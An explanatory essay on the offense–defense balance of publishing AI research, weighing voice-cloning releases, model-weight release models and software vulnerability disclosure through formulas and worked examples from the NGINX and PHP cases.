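# The offense–defense balance of publishing AI research

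## What publishing a result does for attackers and defenders

The offense–defense balance of publishing AI research is how much a published result helps people who want to cause harm with it, compared with how much it helps people who want to prevent that harm. For example, a method for generating lifelike speech can help a phone fraudster, but it can also help a bank recognise synthetic callers. Anyone deciding whether to publish such a method has to ask whether publishing it would lead to more or less harm from misuse than withholding it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) framed the question this way in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argued that the answer varies from field to field, and that AI researchers had too readily borrowed theirs from computer security, where disclosure often does favour defence.

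A web server flaw and a voice-cloning model show how far apart the answers can lie.

In May 2026, F5 released a fix for a flaw in NGINX, its widely used web server software. The security firm Depthfirst had found the flaw by running an AI scanner over the source code, as iTnews reported in *F5 patches 18-year-old AI-found 'Rift' vulnerability in NGINX web server*. The faulty component first calculates how much memory it needs and then copies the data in. If its internal state changes between these two steps, the data runs past the end of the memory set aside for it. On a server with a particular configuration, one crafted request can crash a process. If the machine also lacks a standard protection that shuffles memory addresses, the sender can run code on it. Openwall (2026), a software security project, carried a public notice on 13 May that gave the flaw's age as 18 years and listed versions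 0.6.27 through 1.30.0 as vulnerable.

Attackers benefited from the disclosure almost at once. Depthfirst published technical details and working attack code shortly after the fix came out, and the security company VulnCheck saw the first attacks within days, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of Critical NGINX Vulnerability Begins*. VulnCheck counted roughly 5.7 million internet-facing servers running a potentially vulnerable version, though it expected far fewer to be exploitable. But defenders already had a fix. New Zealand's government cyber security centre, the NCSC, gave only one piece of preventive advice in *CVE-2026-42945 affecting NGINX* (2026), which was to update to the latest patch. An updated server is safe from this flaw however many people have the attack code, so the attackers' gain shrinks as more servers are updated.

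On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Eleven days later the company took the code down because it had found people using the model in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. The project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), does not describe those uses, but it lists impersonation and fraud among the risks. Taking the code down did little to limit access, because the same page still links to a smaller version of the trained model, and a larger version can be downloaded elsewhere, with instructions for cloning a voice from a reference recording.

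By November 2026 the withdrawn model was no longer the main concern. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. It scored 81.2 out of 100 for similarity to the imitated speaker, against 76.1 for the larger VibeVoice, with about an eighth as many parameters. Clark and colleagues released the trained model and the code for running and training it. A software update cannot protect someone who answers a call from a cloned voice. When criminals faked the voice of a company's chief executive in a 2019 case that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, they exploited the habit of treating a familiar voice as proof of identity, which is much harder to change than code.

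### Attackers, defenders and remedies

An *attacker* here is anyone who would use a published result to cause harm on purpose. Attackers have very different means. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) sorts those who threaten computer systems into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. Some states have large teams and their own secret infrastructure. Many thrill seekers can only run tools that somebody else wrote, and insiders may need little technical skill because they already have access. A publication may therefore help an unskilled attacker a great deal even if it gives an intelligence agency nothing new.

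A *defender* is anyone who can use a published result to prevent or reduce the harm, and need not be the person under attack. A publication helps the defence only when it reaches someone who can act on it. Lohn points out that a company may buy its antivirus software from one firm and its protection against floods of traffic from another, while the developers of the software it runs issue the patches. In the NGINX case, F5 wrote the fix and thousands of server operators had to install it, but visitors to their websites did not have to do anything. The list of possible defenders against a cloned voice is longer and less definite. It includes telephone companies, banks, the makers of detection software, and the employee who takes the call.

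That somebody needs a *remedy*, meaning any change that removes or reduces the harm a result makes possible. In software the remedy is usually a patch, but elsewhere it may be partial. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes another voice-cloning method and warns that it may enable impersonation and attempts to fool systems that verify speakers. It recommends that any release define acceptable uses and consider audio watermarks and tested detectors of synthetic speech. These measures could reduce the harm, but they depend on cooperation in a way that the NGINX patch does not. A fraudster can ignore the terms of use, and a detector protects nobody until someone installs it on the line.

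Whether an AI model itself can be fixed depends on who holds it. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers and answers requests that users send, so the provider can correct it, filter it or switch it off for everyone at once. Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. If a model has *open weights*, anyone can download, alter and keep them. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it. Microsoft could therefore disable the online demonstration of VibeVoice but could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

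### The forms a publication can take

Researchers can usually choose how much of their work to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe list the things a researcher might release: a basic insight, detailed results, code, datasets, a trained model, or an easy-to-use tool. Each of these helps different people.

The insight behind VoxMel is to generate a coarse picture of the sound step by step and fill in the fine detail afterwards, without feeding that detail back into the next step. In a test on a small version of the model, Guan and colleagues found that this change cut the word error rate from about 30% to under 2%. Knowing this would greatly help a speech laboratory that had been stuck, but it would not help a fraudster who could not build a speech model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a strong insight to matter most to highly capable actors who nearly found it themselves.

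A detailed method, with component sizes and training settings, spares a competent engineer much of the trial and error. Experts can often rebuild a program from the paper that describes it, so releasing the code makes the most difference to people who cannot. Releasing data matters when the data is scarce. Clark and colleagues trained their model on 6.1 million hours of speech from public and private collections but released only the weights and code, so anyone repeating the training from scratch would still have to find the recordings.

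Publishing the weights removes that obstacle and the computing cost, which helps people who could not have paid to train the model. ZONOS3-Mini was trained for 375,000 steps on data-centre chips, but the finished model needs only a phone. A tool with a simple interface removes most of the remaining need for skill. If the tool is hosted, though, its provider keeps some control over who uses it and for what, which a researcher gives up by posting the weights.

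All of this applies to defenders too. A paper without code is harder to use, both for a petty criminal and for a small company trying to protect its customers. Leaving something out may not limit its use for long, since a publication often prompts others to do follow-up work that makes it easier to apply. Still, attackers and defenders do not always need the same things. An NGINX operator could manage with just a version number, 1.30.1 or 1.31.0. The working attack code, which was disclosed separately, may have helped some operators test their own machines, but SecurityWeek also cited it as a reason to expect wider attacks.

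Whether a paper presents an attack or a defence does not determine which side it helps. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a position paper, argues that the field rewards work on attacks too strongly compared with work on defences. It also considers the reply that a field which does not yet understand its main threats may reasonably need more attack research. Even if the complaint is right, the number of attack papers does not show whom they helped. Depthfirst's finding was an attack, and it led to the repair of an 18-year-old vulnerability. Defensive work can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that detect software vulnerabilities, which may help malicious actors find and exploit them.

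### Where the term comes from

The phrase "offense–defense balance" comes from the study of war between states. Lohn credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory in 1978. Jervis studied when states that want only to be safe end up threatening one another. He argued that the easier attacking is compared with defending, the more reason each state has to fear its neighbours' weapons, and the more tempted it is to strike first.

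Scholars then disagreed for decades about what the offense–defense balance measured, and critics complained that the theory had no agreed definition of it. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defined it as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on the forces already in place. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the defender has the easier task.

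Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, loosened the definition so that it would also fit conflicts without territory, such as cyberattacks. Informally, they write, the balance is the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". More formally, they start from a function F(A, D), which gives the degree of success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Choose a level of success that would count as a win, and let A\* be the smallest investment that achieves it. Their measure is then

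R(D) = D / A\*

R inverts the older ratio, so a higher number means an easier attack. If an invader needs to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, R is 1/3. If a hacker can get through $1 million of protection for $100,000, R is 10.

On this measure, the offense–defense balance depends on the objective, the kind of conflict and the actors involved, and it can change with how much the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. Half a wall is much less than half as effective as a whole one because invaders can walk around the end, so a defender who doubles spending to complete the wall can more than double the attacker's difficulty.

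Lohn reaches a similar view from the literature on cyber conflict. Military planners have a rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Many writers on cyber conflict believe the attacker has the advantage, but there is no consensus. People also use "offense–defense balance" to refer to different things: the money each side spends, the damage done, or the inconvenience of staying safe. Lohn doubts that one definition could serve all these purposes and thinks it more useful to ask what would shift the balance further towards defense.

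Shevlane and Dafoe extended the idea of an offense–defense balance from weapons to knowledge. They were responding to a debate that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 and withheld the weights of the larger versions for fear of misuse. They define the balance for a piece of knowledge as how much it benefits attackers relative to defenders within some existing context. The context matters because a particular publication can help defenders more even when attackers have the advantage in the conflict overall. Many people think hackers generally have the easier job, for example, but that does not tell us whether F5 should have announced the flaw in NGINX.

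The idea that disclosure can help either attackers or defenders predates the 2019 debate. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who compared open-source software with minefields. Programmers who see a flaw in public code can repair it, whereas an army that publishes the location of its mines learns little from outsiders and helps the enemy avoid them. They also cite Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, who asked whether a government should reveal the weak points of nuclear power plants. Their answer depended on how likely terrorists were to know about the weak points already and whether openness would lead to repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe include both considerations in their longer list of factors for research.

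### What the question leaves out

The balance concerns deliberate misuse, not harm that a technology causes without anyone intending an attack, such as unemployment or military instability as the technology spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that much of the same reasoning applies to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. One difference is that the fault then lies in the technology itself, so its developers may be able to fix it before they publish.

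The balance covers only one side of the case for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside how published science contributes to economic growth and quality of life, helps other scientists, and lets the public see what laboratories are doing. They warn that their analysis should be only one input to a decision about publication. A result can therefore favour attackers and still be worth publishing. For example, a small speech model that runs on a phone and handles dozens of languages has many legitimate uses, and someone deciding whether to release it would have to weigh those against the fraud it makes easier.

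## The factors that decide the balance, and a formula for weighing them

Peter Swire's model, the older of the two that Shevlane and Dafoe drew on, starts from two slogans that cannot both be true in every situation: the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships."

### When secrecy works

In a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, Swire asks two questions about any disclosure: how much does it help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much does it help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem? Answering "a little" or "a lot" to each gives four cases.

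| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The minefield is an example of the military case, and a flaw in public code is an example of the open-source case. Disclosing information that is already in the public domain changes little for either side. The information-sharing case is hard to judge because disclosure helps both sides a lot and could tip the balance either way.

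Software tends to differ from a minefield because attackers can keep trying. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) gave the example of a pit covered with leaves. An intruder who does not know about the pit may well fall in, but if the intruder gets out, or a companion sees the fall, the next one will walk around it. Similarly, attackers can probe a common program repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell others, so hiding its design does not protect it for long. Keeping the position of a hidden camera secret is more useful, because burglars can walk past it many times without finding out where it is.

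The value of secrecy therefore depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. In *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire had allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate. The model ranks its quantities only as high or low, so it cannot settle cases where both sides gain substantially.

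### A race to find weaknesses

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) distinguishes general information that terrorists could use, such as the average loads on power lines, from information about a known weakness at a particular site.

When the released information is general, the government still has to find weaknesses to repair, and the terrorists still have to find weaknesses to attack. A release speeds up both searches. Waiting hurts the terrorists because the government keeps repairing weaknesses while they search. If the government searches much faster, the terrorists do best to attack early, and they will rarely hit a high-value target. If the terrorists search much faster, any release is a mistake. Shapiro and Siegel think the government usually has the advantage, because outside researchers can join its search, while a small underground group can do hardly any research.

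One of their examples is a study of fingerprint checks at the US border. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade the checks by making their prints harder to read. They also found a remedy, scanning more fingers whenever a print was poor, and the border programme began adopting a version of it. Terrorists could have used the same data before anyone thought of the fix.

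Once someone has found a weakness in a site, publishing it makes terrorists more likely to know about the site, but may make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists attack any site they know about, and that publicity leads to improvements that cut their chance of success from 50% to 30%. If there was already an 80% chance that they knew about the site, publishing lowers the chance of a successful attack from 40% to at most 30%. If there was only a 20% chance that they knew, publishing could raise the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 30%.

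A government could warn the site's owner privately instead. Shapiro and Siegel doubt that this is enough when the owner would suffer only part of the harm from an attack. Power companies, for example, kept few spares for their large custom-built transformers, which can take months to replace. They began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had pointed out the danger. Private warnings work even less well for general information, because officials would have to know in advance which experts could find something useful in it.

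Shapiro and Siegel also consider cases with several possible targets. Publishing a weakness may lead to better protection at one site and so send the attackers to their second choice, which the government may value more. Calculating the balance for each site separately would leave out this effect.

Officials may have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if officials released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. Sixty per cent thought changes in the control of information since 2000 had made no difference to public safety or had reduced it. All the respondents came from the alumni network of one professional school. Their answers are evidence of what trained officials believed, but not of whether the extra secrecy did damage.

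### Shevlane and Dafoe's list

A scientific result can be much harder to find than a weak point in a power grid. It can also be harder to use, and there may be no defence against it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore divide each side's gain into several factors.

For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe begin with *counterfactual possession*, which means that an attacker would have the knowledge even without the publication. The attacker might discover the result independently or get it from another attacker. Both depend on where the expertise and resources are. In the debate over GPT-2, for example, some people worried about state disinformation campaigns, but a state may employ researchers who could do the work themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one should consider all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They add that many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, but far fewer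 could have come up with the idea behind it.

Researchers often make the related argument that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this when deciding whether to publish, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise five laboratories could each publish a dangerous result because each expected the other four to do so. But a laboratory that holds back while the others publish gives up the benefits of publication and prevents very little harm, so their rule makes most sense where a field has some prospect of acting together.

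The next factor is *absorption*, the ability to understand and use a published result. Attackers have to notice the work and understand it, which depends partly on how the researchers present it. They may also need equipment, money or knowledge that the publication does not supply. Finally, some knowledge can be used for purposes its authors did not intend. For example, the design of a detection system can show an attacker how to avoid detection. But knowledge that helps attackers does not always help defenders. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps somebody make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter against one.

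Defenders also gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and would otherwise have lacked it. The publication may give them an idea for a defence or alert them to a threat. An alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but much less so when the misuse is obvious, as with voice cloning. Some defenders would have had the idea anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that Facebook employed many AI researchers and was probably better placed than most attackers to discover how AI could be misused on its own platform.

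The remaining factors apply only to defenders, who need a remedy as well as the knowledge:

- **Resources for finding a solution.** How many more people or organisations will work on the problem because of the publication?
- **Availability of a solution.** Could a superficial change remove the weakness, or is it part of how the system works? If defenders can detect an attack, is that enough to stop or deter it? Some attacks may overwhelm any defence.
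- **Cost of spreading the solution.** The owner of a website can change its code for every visitor at once. Replacing locks, or changing how people recognise one another over the telephone, requires action from a great many people.

The greater the possible harm, the more publication helps or hurts, so a flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives a later list of six elements, including an AI system's raw capability, how easily people can modify it, and the safeguards around it. This list is for judging whether a whole system threatens society more than it protects it. Shevlane and Dafoe's list is more useful for a single publication because it starts from what each side would have had without that publication.

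### An expression for expected harm

Shevlane and Dafoe do not attach numbers to their factors or say how to combine them. The following expression is a simplification, but it shows how the main ones interact:

harm added = sum over attackers of (chance they lack the result) × (chance they can use it) × (harm they would do with it)

harm averted = (chance defenders lack the result) × (chance a remedy exists) × (share of targets covered in time) × (harm a complete remedy would prevent)

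net effect = harm added − harm averted

"Lack" means "would lack without the publication." A positive net effect means that publishing increases misuse. The formula has no separate terms for how well defenders absorb the research or for their resources for finding a solution, but these affect both the chance of a remedy and the share of targets it reaches.

Suppose a researcher has found a way to break into a widely used type of device. All the numbers here are invented, and harm is measured in millions of dollars.

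| Attacker | Chance they lack it | Chance they can use it | Harm | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | 10% | 100% | 50 | 5 |
| Skilled criminals | 80% | 50% | 30 | 12 |
| Amateurs | 100% | 10% | 10 | 1 |

Publishing adds $18 million of expected harm, two-thirds of it from the skilled criminals. The state agency could do the most damage, but it probably has the method already.

Now suppose there is a 60% chance that defenders lack the result and a 90% chance that a remedy exists, and that the remedy would reach 80% of devices in time. Attackers who would have had the method anyway, chiefly the state agency, would do $50 million of harm if nobody stopped them. The expected harm averted is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 50, or $21.6 million. Publishing reduces expected harm by a net $3.6 million.

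If the devices have no automatic updates and the remedy reaches only 30% of them in time, the harm averted falls to $8.1 million. Publishing then increases expected harm by $9.9 million, even though the attackers and the remedy are the same. Publishing breaks even when the remedy reaches two-thirds of the devices in time.

The expression overstates the harm because it ignores that the remedy also protects devices from attackers who learned the method from the publication. At 80% coverage, those attackers could do only 18 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about $5 million of harm, not $18 million. Allowing for this lowers the break-even point to about 42% coverage, so publishing would still increase harm at 30%.

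An estimate that averages over very different attackers may also be badly wrong. Suppose half of a group are experts who already have the result and half are novices who could not use it. Multiplying the share who lack the result (50%) by the share who could use it (50%) suggests that a quarter of the group would gain from publication, when nobody would. The attackers who gain most are those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the *Goldilocks zone*. They can apply the result but could not have discovered it.

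### How the gain shrinks with time

An attacker who lacks a result today may have it next year. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this into a model of whether a laboratory should release the weights of an AI model. If the laboratory withholds them, other actors may still obtain an adequate substitute by developing one, stealing the weights, or waiting for a competitor's release. Actor i does so at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model would give that actor a capability worth q, the expected gain from immediate release, measured at time t, is

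gain = q · e^(−λt)

For example, at a rate of 0.5 per year, the average wait is two years. After one year the actor still has a 61% chance of lacking a substitute, so release is worth 0.61q to that actor at that point.

Withholding a model's weights may delay defenders more than attackers. Commey points out that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may find a substitute sooner than a small organisation trying to defend itself, although people who argue for withholding often assume that it mainly delays attackers. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a higher rate, withholding gives them more time with the capability than it gives defenders, even after discounting the future. And if the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to defenders' expected capability than to attackers'.

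Commey gives two cases in which release adds more to attackers' expected capability than to defenders'. In the first, q is 1 for both sides, but attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After one year, release has added 0.819 for attackers and 0.223 for defenders, who would probably have had a substitute anyway. In the second, attackers find substitutes faster, at 2 a year against 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders. After one year, release has added 0.677 for attackers and 0.607 for defenders, so the substitution rates alone don't determine which side gains more.

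These gains also don't cover everyone. Commey treats opportunistic attackers separately because they have few other ways to get a comparable model. Their λ is close to zero, so they gain almost the full value of q from a release.

To compare release with controlled access, Commey adds the harm from opportunistic misuse, the benefits of wider use and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. In a simple linear version of the model, the case for release becomes stronger as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, because withholding then denies them less. Let θ be the net cost of release if these attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the start. Let ρ be the annual rate at which the model discounts the future. If θ is between 0 and 1, release beats control once the attackers' rate exceeds

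λ\* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Commey's baseline value for ρ is 0.35. If θ is 0.5, λ\* is also 0.35, so release is better when attackers would take less than about 2.9 years on average to catch up. If θ is 0.8, the average has to be under about 8.6 months. There isn't always a threshold. If opportunistic misuse or the loss from irreversibility is large enough, control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers catch up. Release is better even if they never catch up, provided its other benefits are large enough.

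Defenders can lower the threshold by using wide access well. For example, people who maintain different programs may find and fix problems that a single security team would miss. Commey shows that the case for release gets stronger as this distributed work becomes more productive, provided that release reaches enough additional defenders. The calculation must account for any safeguards that obstruct defenders' work and for defenders who would have found a substitute under controlled access.

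### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Commey also ran a more elaborate, nonlinear version of the model. It compares four policies: controlled access, immediate open release with default safeguards, immediate open release with minimal restrictions, and early access for selected defenders before public release. Early access helps only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers catch up. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded which policy did best in each.

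Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first option in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of values that Commey allowed for each input, and none of the ranges came from data, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

The results depended heavily on the ranges chosen. Controlled access won in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights won in 33.4%. An analyst could therefore make controlled access look like a rare exception or a leading option by changing only the ranges.

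The study is more informative about which inputs matter. Controlled access won in 25.3% of combinations in the quarter with the slowest attacker substitution and 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a much bigger difference. Controlled access won in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. So in this model, an argument based only on how soon a rival state will catch up leaves out a more important factor. But nobody has measured how much harm comes from attackers whom only public release would enable. Commey lists this among six quantities that a real decision would need, along with the time each side takes to get a substitute and the time defenders take to turn access into working protection.

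### From model weights to research results

The basic comparison applies to research results as well as model weights. Withholding a paper delays only those who would not have found the result elsewhere, and it may delay defenders more than attackers. In the expected-harm expression, the factor e^(−λt) can stand for the "chance they lack the result", with a separate rate λ for each group. Giving defenders early access is much like delaying the disclosure of a software flaw, and economists have studied how long that delay should be.

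Commey's baseline assumes that everyone can use released weights immediately, but someone with only a paper may have to write code, gather data and train a system first. An extension of the baseline gives attackers and defenders separate delays after release. In that version, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first option only if defenders start using the released weights sooner than sophisticated attackers do. The extension fits research papers better because the two sides may differ greatly in how quickly they can build on a paper.

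Some of Commey's policies have no real equivalent for knowledge. Nobody can cut off a person who has learned a method the way a provider can cut off a user of a hosted model. A paper also has no default safeguards that a casual attacker would have to remove. Leaving out the code may serve a similar purpose, though it would also hinder defenders.

Commey's model compares the capabilities of the two sides. A capable AI model can keep helping an attacker find new weaknesses, but knowledge of one software flaw stops being useful against any machine that has the patch. For that kind of result, the formula needs separate terms for whether a remedy exists and how widely it has spread, which the simpler expression has.

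Commey also disagrees with Shevlane and Dafoe about what should count as a substitute. Commey's λ includes releases by competitors, which Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out of the decision. Suppose attackers would get a result by theft or their own work at a rate of 0.2 a year, and from a competitor's publication at a rate of 0.5. With both routes included, attackers have a 50% chance of still lacking the result after a year. Without the competitor's publication, the chance is 82%, and publishing looks considerably more harmful. A laboratory that cannot influence its competitors should use the lower figure, but a conference or funder setting a rule for all laboratories should use the higher one.

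## Why disclosing software flaws has usually helped defenders

Software security is the field where publication has the best record of helping defenders. A patch is usually possible and it is clear who should write it, so the outcome depends mostly on whether defenders can write and install the patch before attackers learn about the flaw and work out how to use it.

### The life of a flaw

Usually, someone discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software. The vendor then writes a patch and releases it with a public notice, and users install it. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, went through these steps in 2026, and attackers and defenders each gained and lost time along the way.

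An outside audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew how to use this to take over a server. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and that the security team decided by consensus. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. Defenders lost at least a year and a half, during which any attacker who found the flaw could have used it because there was no patch.

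On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif sent PHP a report that made the danger clear. Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. The private reports began the defenders' *head start*, the time between when defenders get a result and when attackers do. But a report is only useful once someone has checked it. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid developers. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that one of them must read each report and try to reproduce the problem before it gets a verdict.

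While PHP's maintainers wrote the patch, other companies prepared protections under an *embargo*, an agreed period in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of this work, with partners that included Wiz and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Preparing more defenders meant trusting more people with the secret. Rumours reached social media two days before the release. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Then Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch early, published software containing the fix before PHP released it. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

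PHP released the patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned and 71 days after Calif's report. By then, defenders had lost their head start over at least one attacker. Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, before the rumours began, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

Operators learned from the public notice that they had to update, but attackers also learned where to look. The notice helped operators of old systems much less, because PHP patches only version 8.2 and later. Greig cited an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Their operators could still block suspicious traffic or take a site offline, as companies and governments did with hundreds of websites that day.

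### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and secrecy

Someone who finds a flaw can publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure. Users learn of the danger immediately and the vendor comes under as much pressure as possible, but attackers also learn of the flaw before there is a patch. Another PHP flaw became public this way two days after the October patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that PHP was still preparing a fix. For almost four weeks, therefore, attackers could read about the flaw while no server had an official patch for it.

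The finder can instead keep the flaw secret. This protects users, including those who would have been slow to update, for as long as nobody else finds it. But the vendor then has little reason to hurry, or doesn't know about the problem if the finder hasn't reported it, and users can't protect themselves from a flaw they have never heard of. An intelligence agency may keep a flaw secret because it wants to use it.

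In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher first reports a flaw to whoever can fix it, then tells the public after a fix is released or a deadline passes. The private report gives defenders a head start, and the deadline stops the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely. This is now the norm among security researchers, though they still argue about how long the deadline should be.

A long embargo doesn't guarantee a good patch. PHP's maintainers and their partners had ten weeks to prepare the October release, but one of the fixes was still incomplete. The maintainers repaired it in November along with other critical flaws (Arghire 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

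### How a deadline changes the vendor's choice

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how long a public body should keep a flaw secret to minimize the total cost to society. In their model, the vendor knows the disclosure deadline and decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more money, but working slowly leaves customers at risk. Because the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, for example through lost sales, it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society.

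A simplified version shows why a deadline helps. Let T be the day on which the planner will publish the flaw and τ the day on which the vendor releases the patch. C(τ) is the cost of producing a patch by then, L(τ, T) is the customers' loss from attacks, and λ is the share of that loss that the vendor bears. The vendor chooses τ to minimise

C(τ) + λ · L(τ, T)

The planner wants to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T), which counts the customers' losses in full. The planner can't choose τ directly, but can influence it by choosing T.

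Suppose, with invented numbers, that producing a patch in τ days costs 3,600/τ thousand dollars. While the flaw is secret, attackers who found it themselves cost customers $1,000 a day. Once the flaw is public, attacks cost customers $16,000 a day until the patch comes out. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, and every customer installs the patch as soon as it is released.

| Policy | Day of patch | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total cost |
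|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 30 | $120,000 | $480,000 | $600,000 |
| 60-day deadline | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Secrecy until the patch | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

If the flaw stays secret, each day of delay costs the vendor only $250, so the vendor takes 120 days to patch it. Immediate publication raises that cost to $4,000 a day, and the vendor patches the flaw by day 30, but customers lose heavily in the meantime. With a 60-day deadline, the vendor would start paying $4,000 a day on day 61, so it finishes the patch on day 60 and customers never face the high rate of attack. No other deadline gives a lower total cost in this example.

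Arora, Telang and Xu found the same pattern in their fuller model. The planner does best to shorten the vendor's protected period, and sometimes the vendor then releases the patch exactly when the period ends. They also found that giving the vendor longer did not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off a feature, the planner can set a shorter deadline. This may still raise the total cost, because early publication exposes users who can't protect themselves this way.

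The argument for a deadline depends on several conditions, one of which is that the vendor loses enough by missing it. In the example, a vendor that bore only 1% of its customers' losses would take 600 days to patch the flaw under secrecy and 150 days with a 60-day deadline. The total cost would still rise from $606,000 to $1,524,000, because customers would spend 90 days facing attackers who had read the notice. A volunteer project may be in a similar position, since it has no sales to lose and may have nobody free to do the work.

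Users also have to install the patch, and many do so slowly. The deadline motivates the vendor only if it believes publication will follow.

Disclosure helps defenders only if secrecy is also unreliable. If no attacker could find the flaw independently, keeping it secret would not harm customers. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software vendors, users who decide whether an update is worth installing, and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy in that game only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply.

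The best deadline also gets shorter when attackers can search for flaws more easily. If attacks on the secret flaw cost customers $4,000 a day instead of $1,000, the best deadline in the example falls from 60 days to 30. Cutting the cost of writing a patch by three quarters has the same effect. AI may bring both changes, but not necessarily at the same time. A shorter deadline is easier to justify when the vendor can also write patches faster.

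### Evidence on vendors and attackers

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether disclosure speeds up patches, using records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a secret flaw had a steady 1% chance of being patched each day, raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

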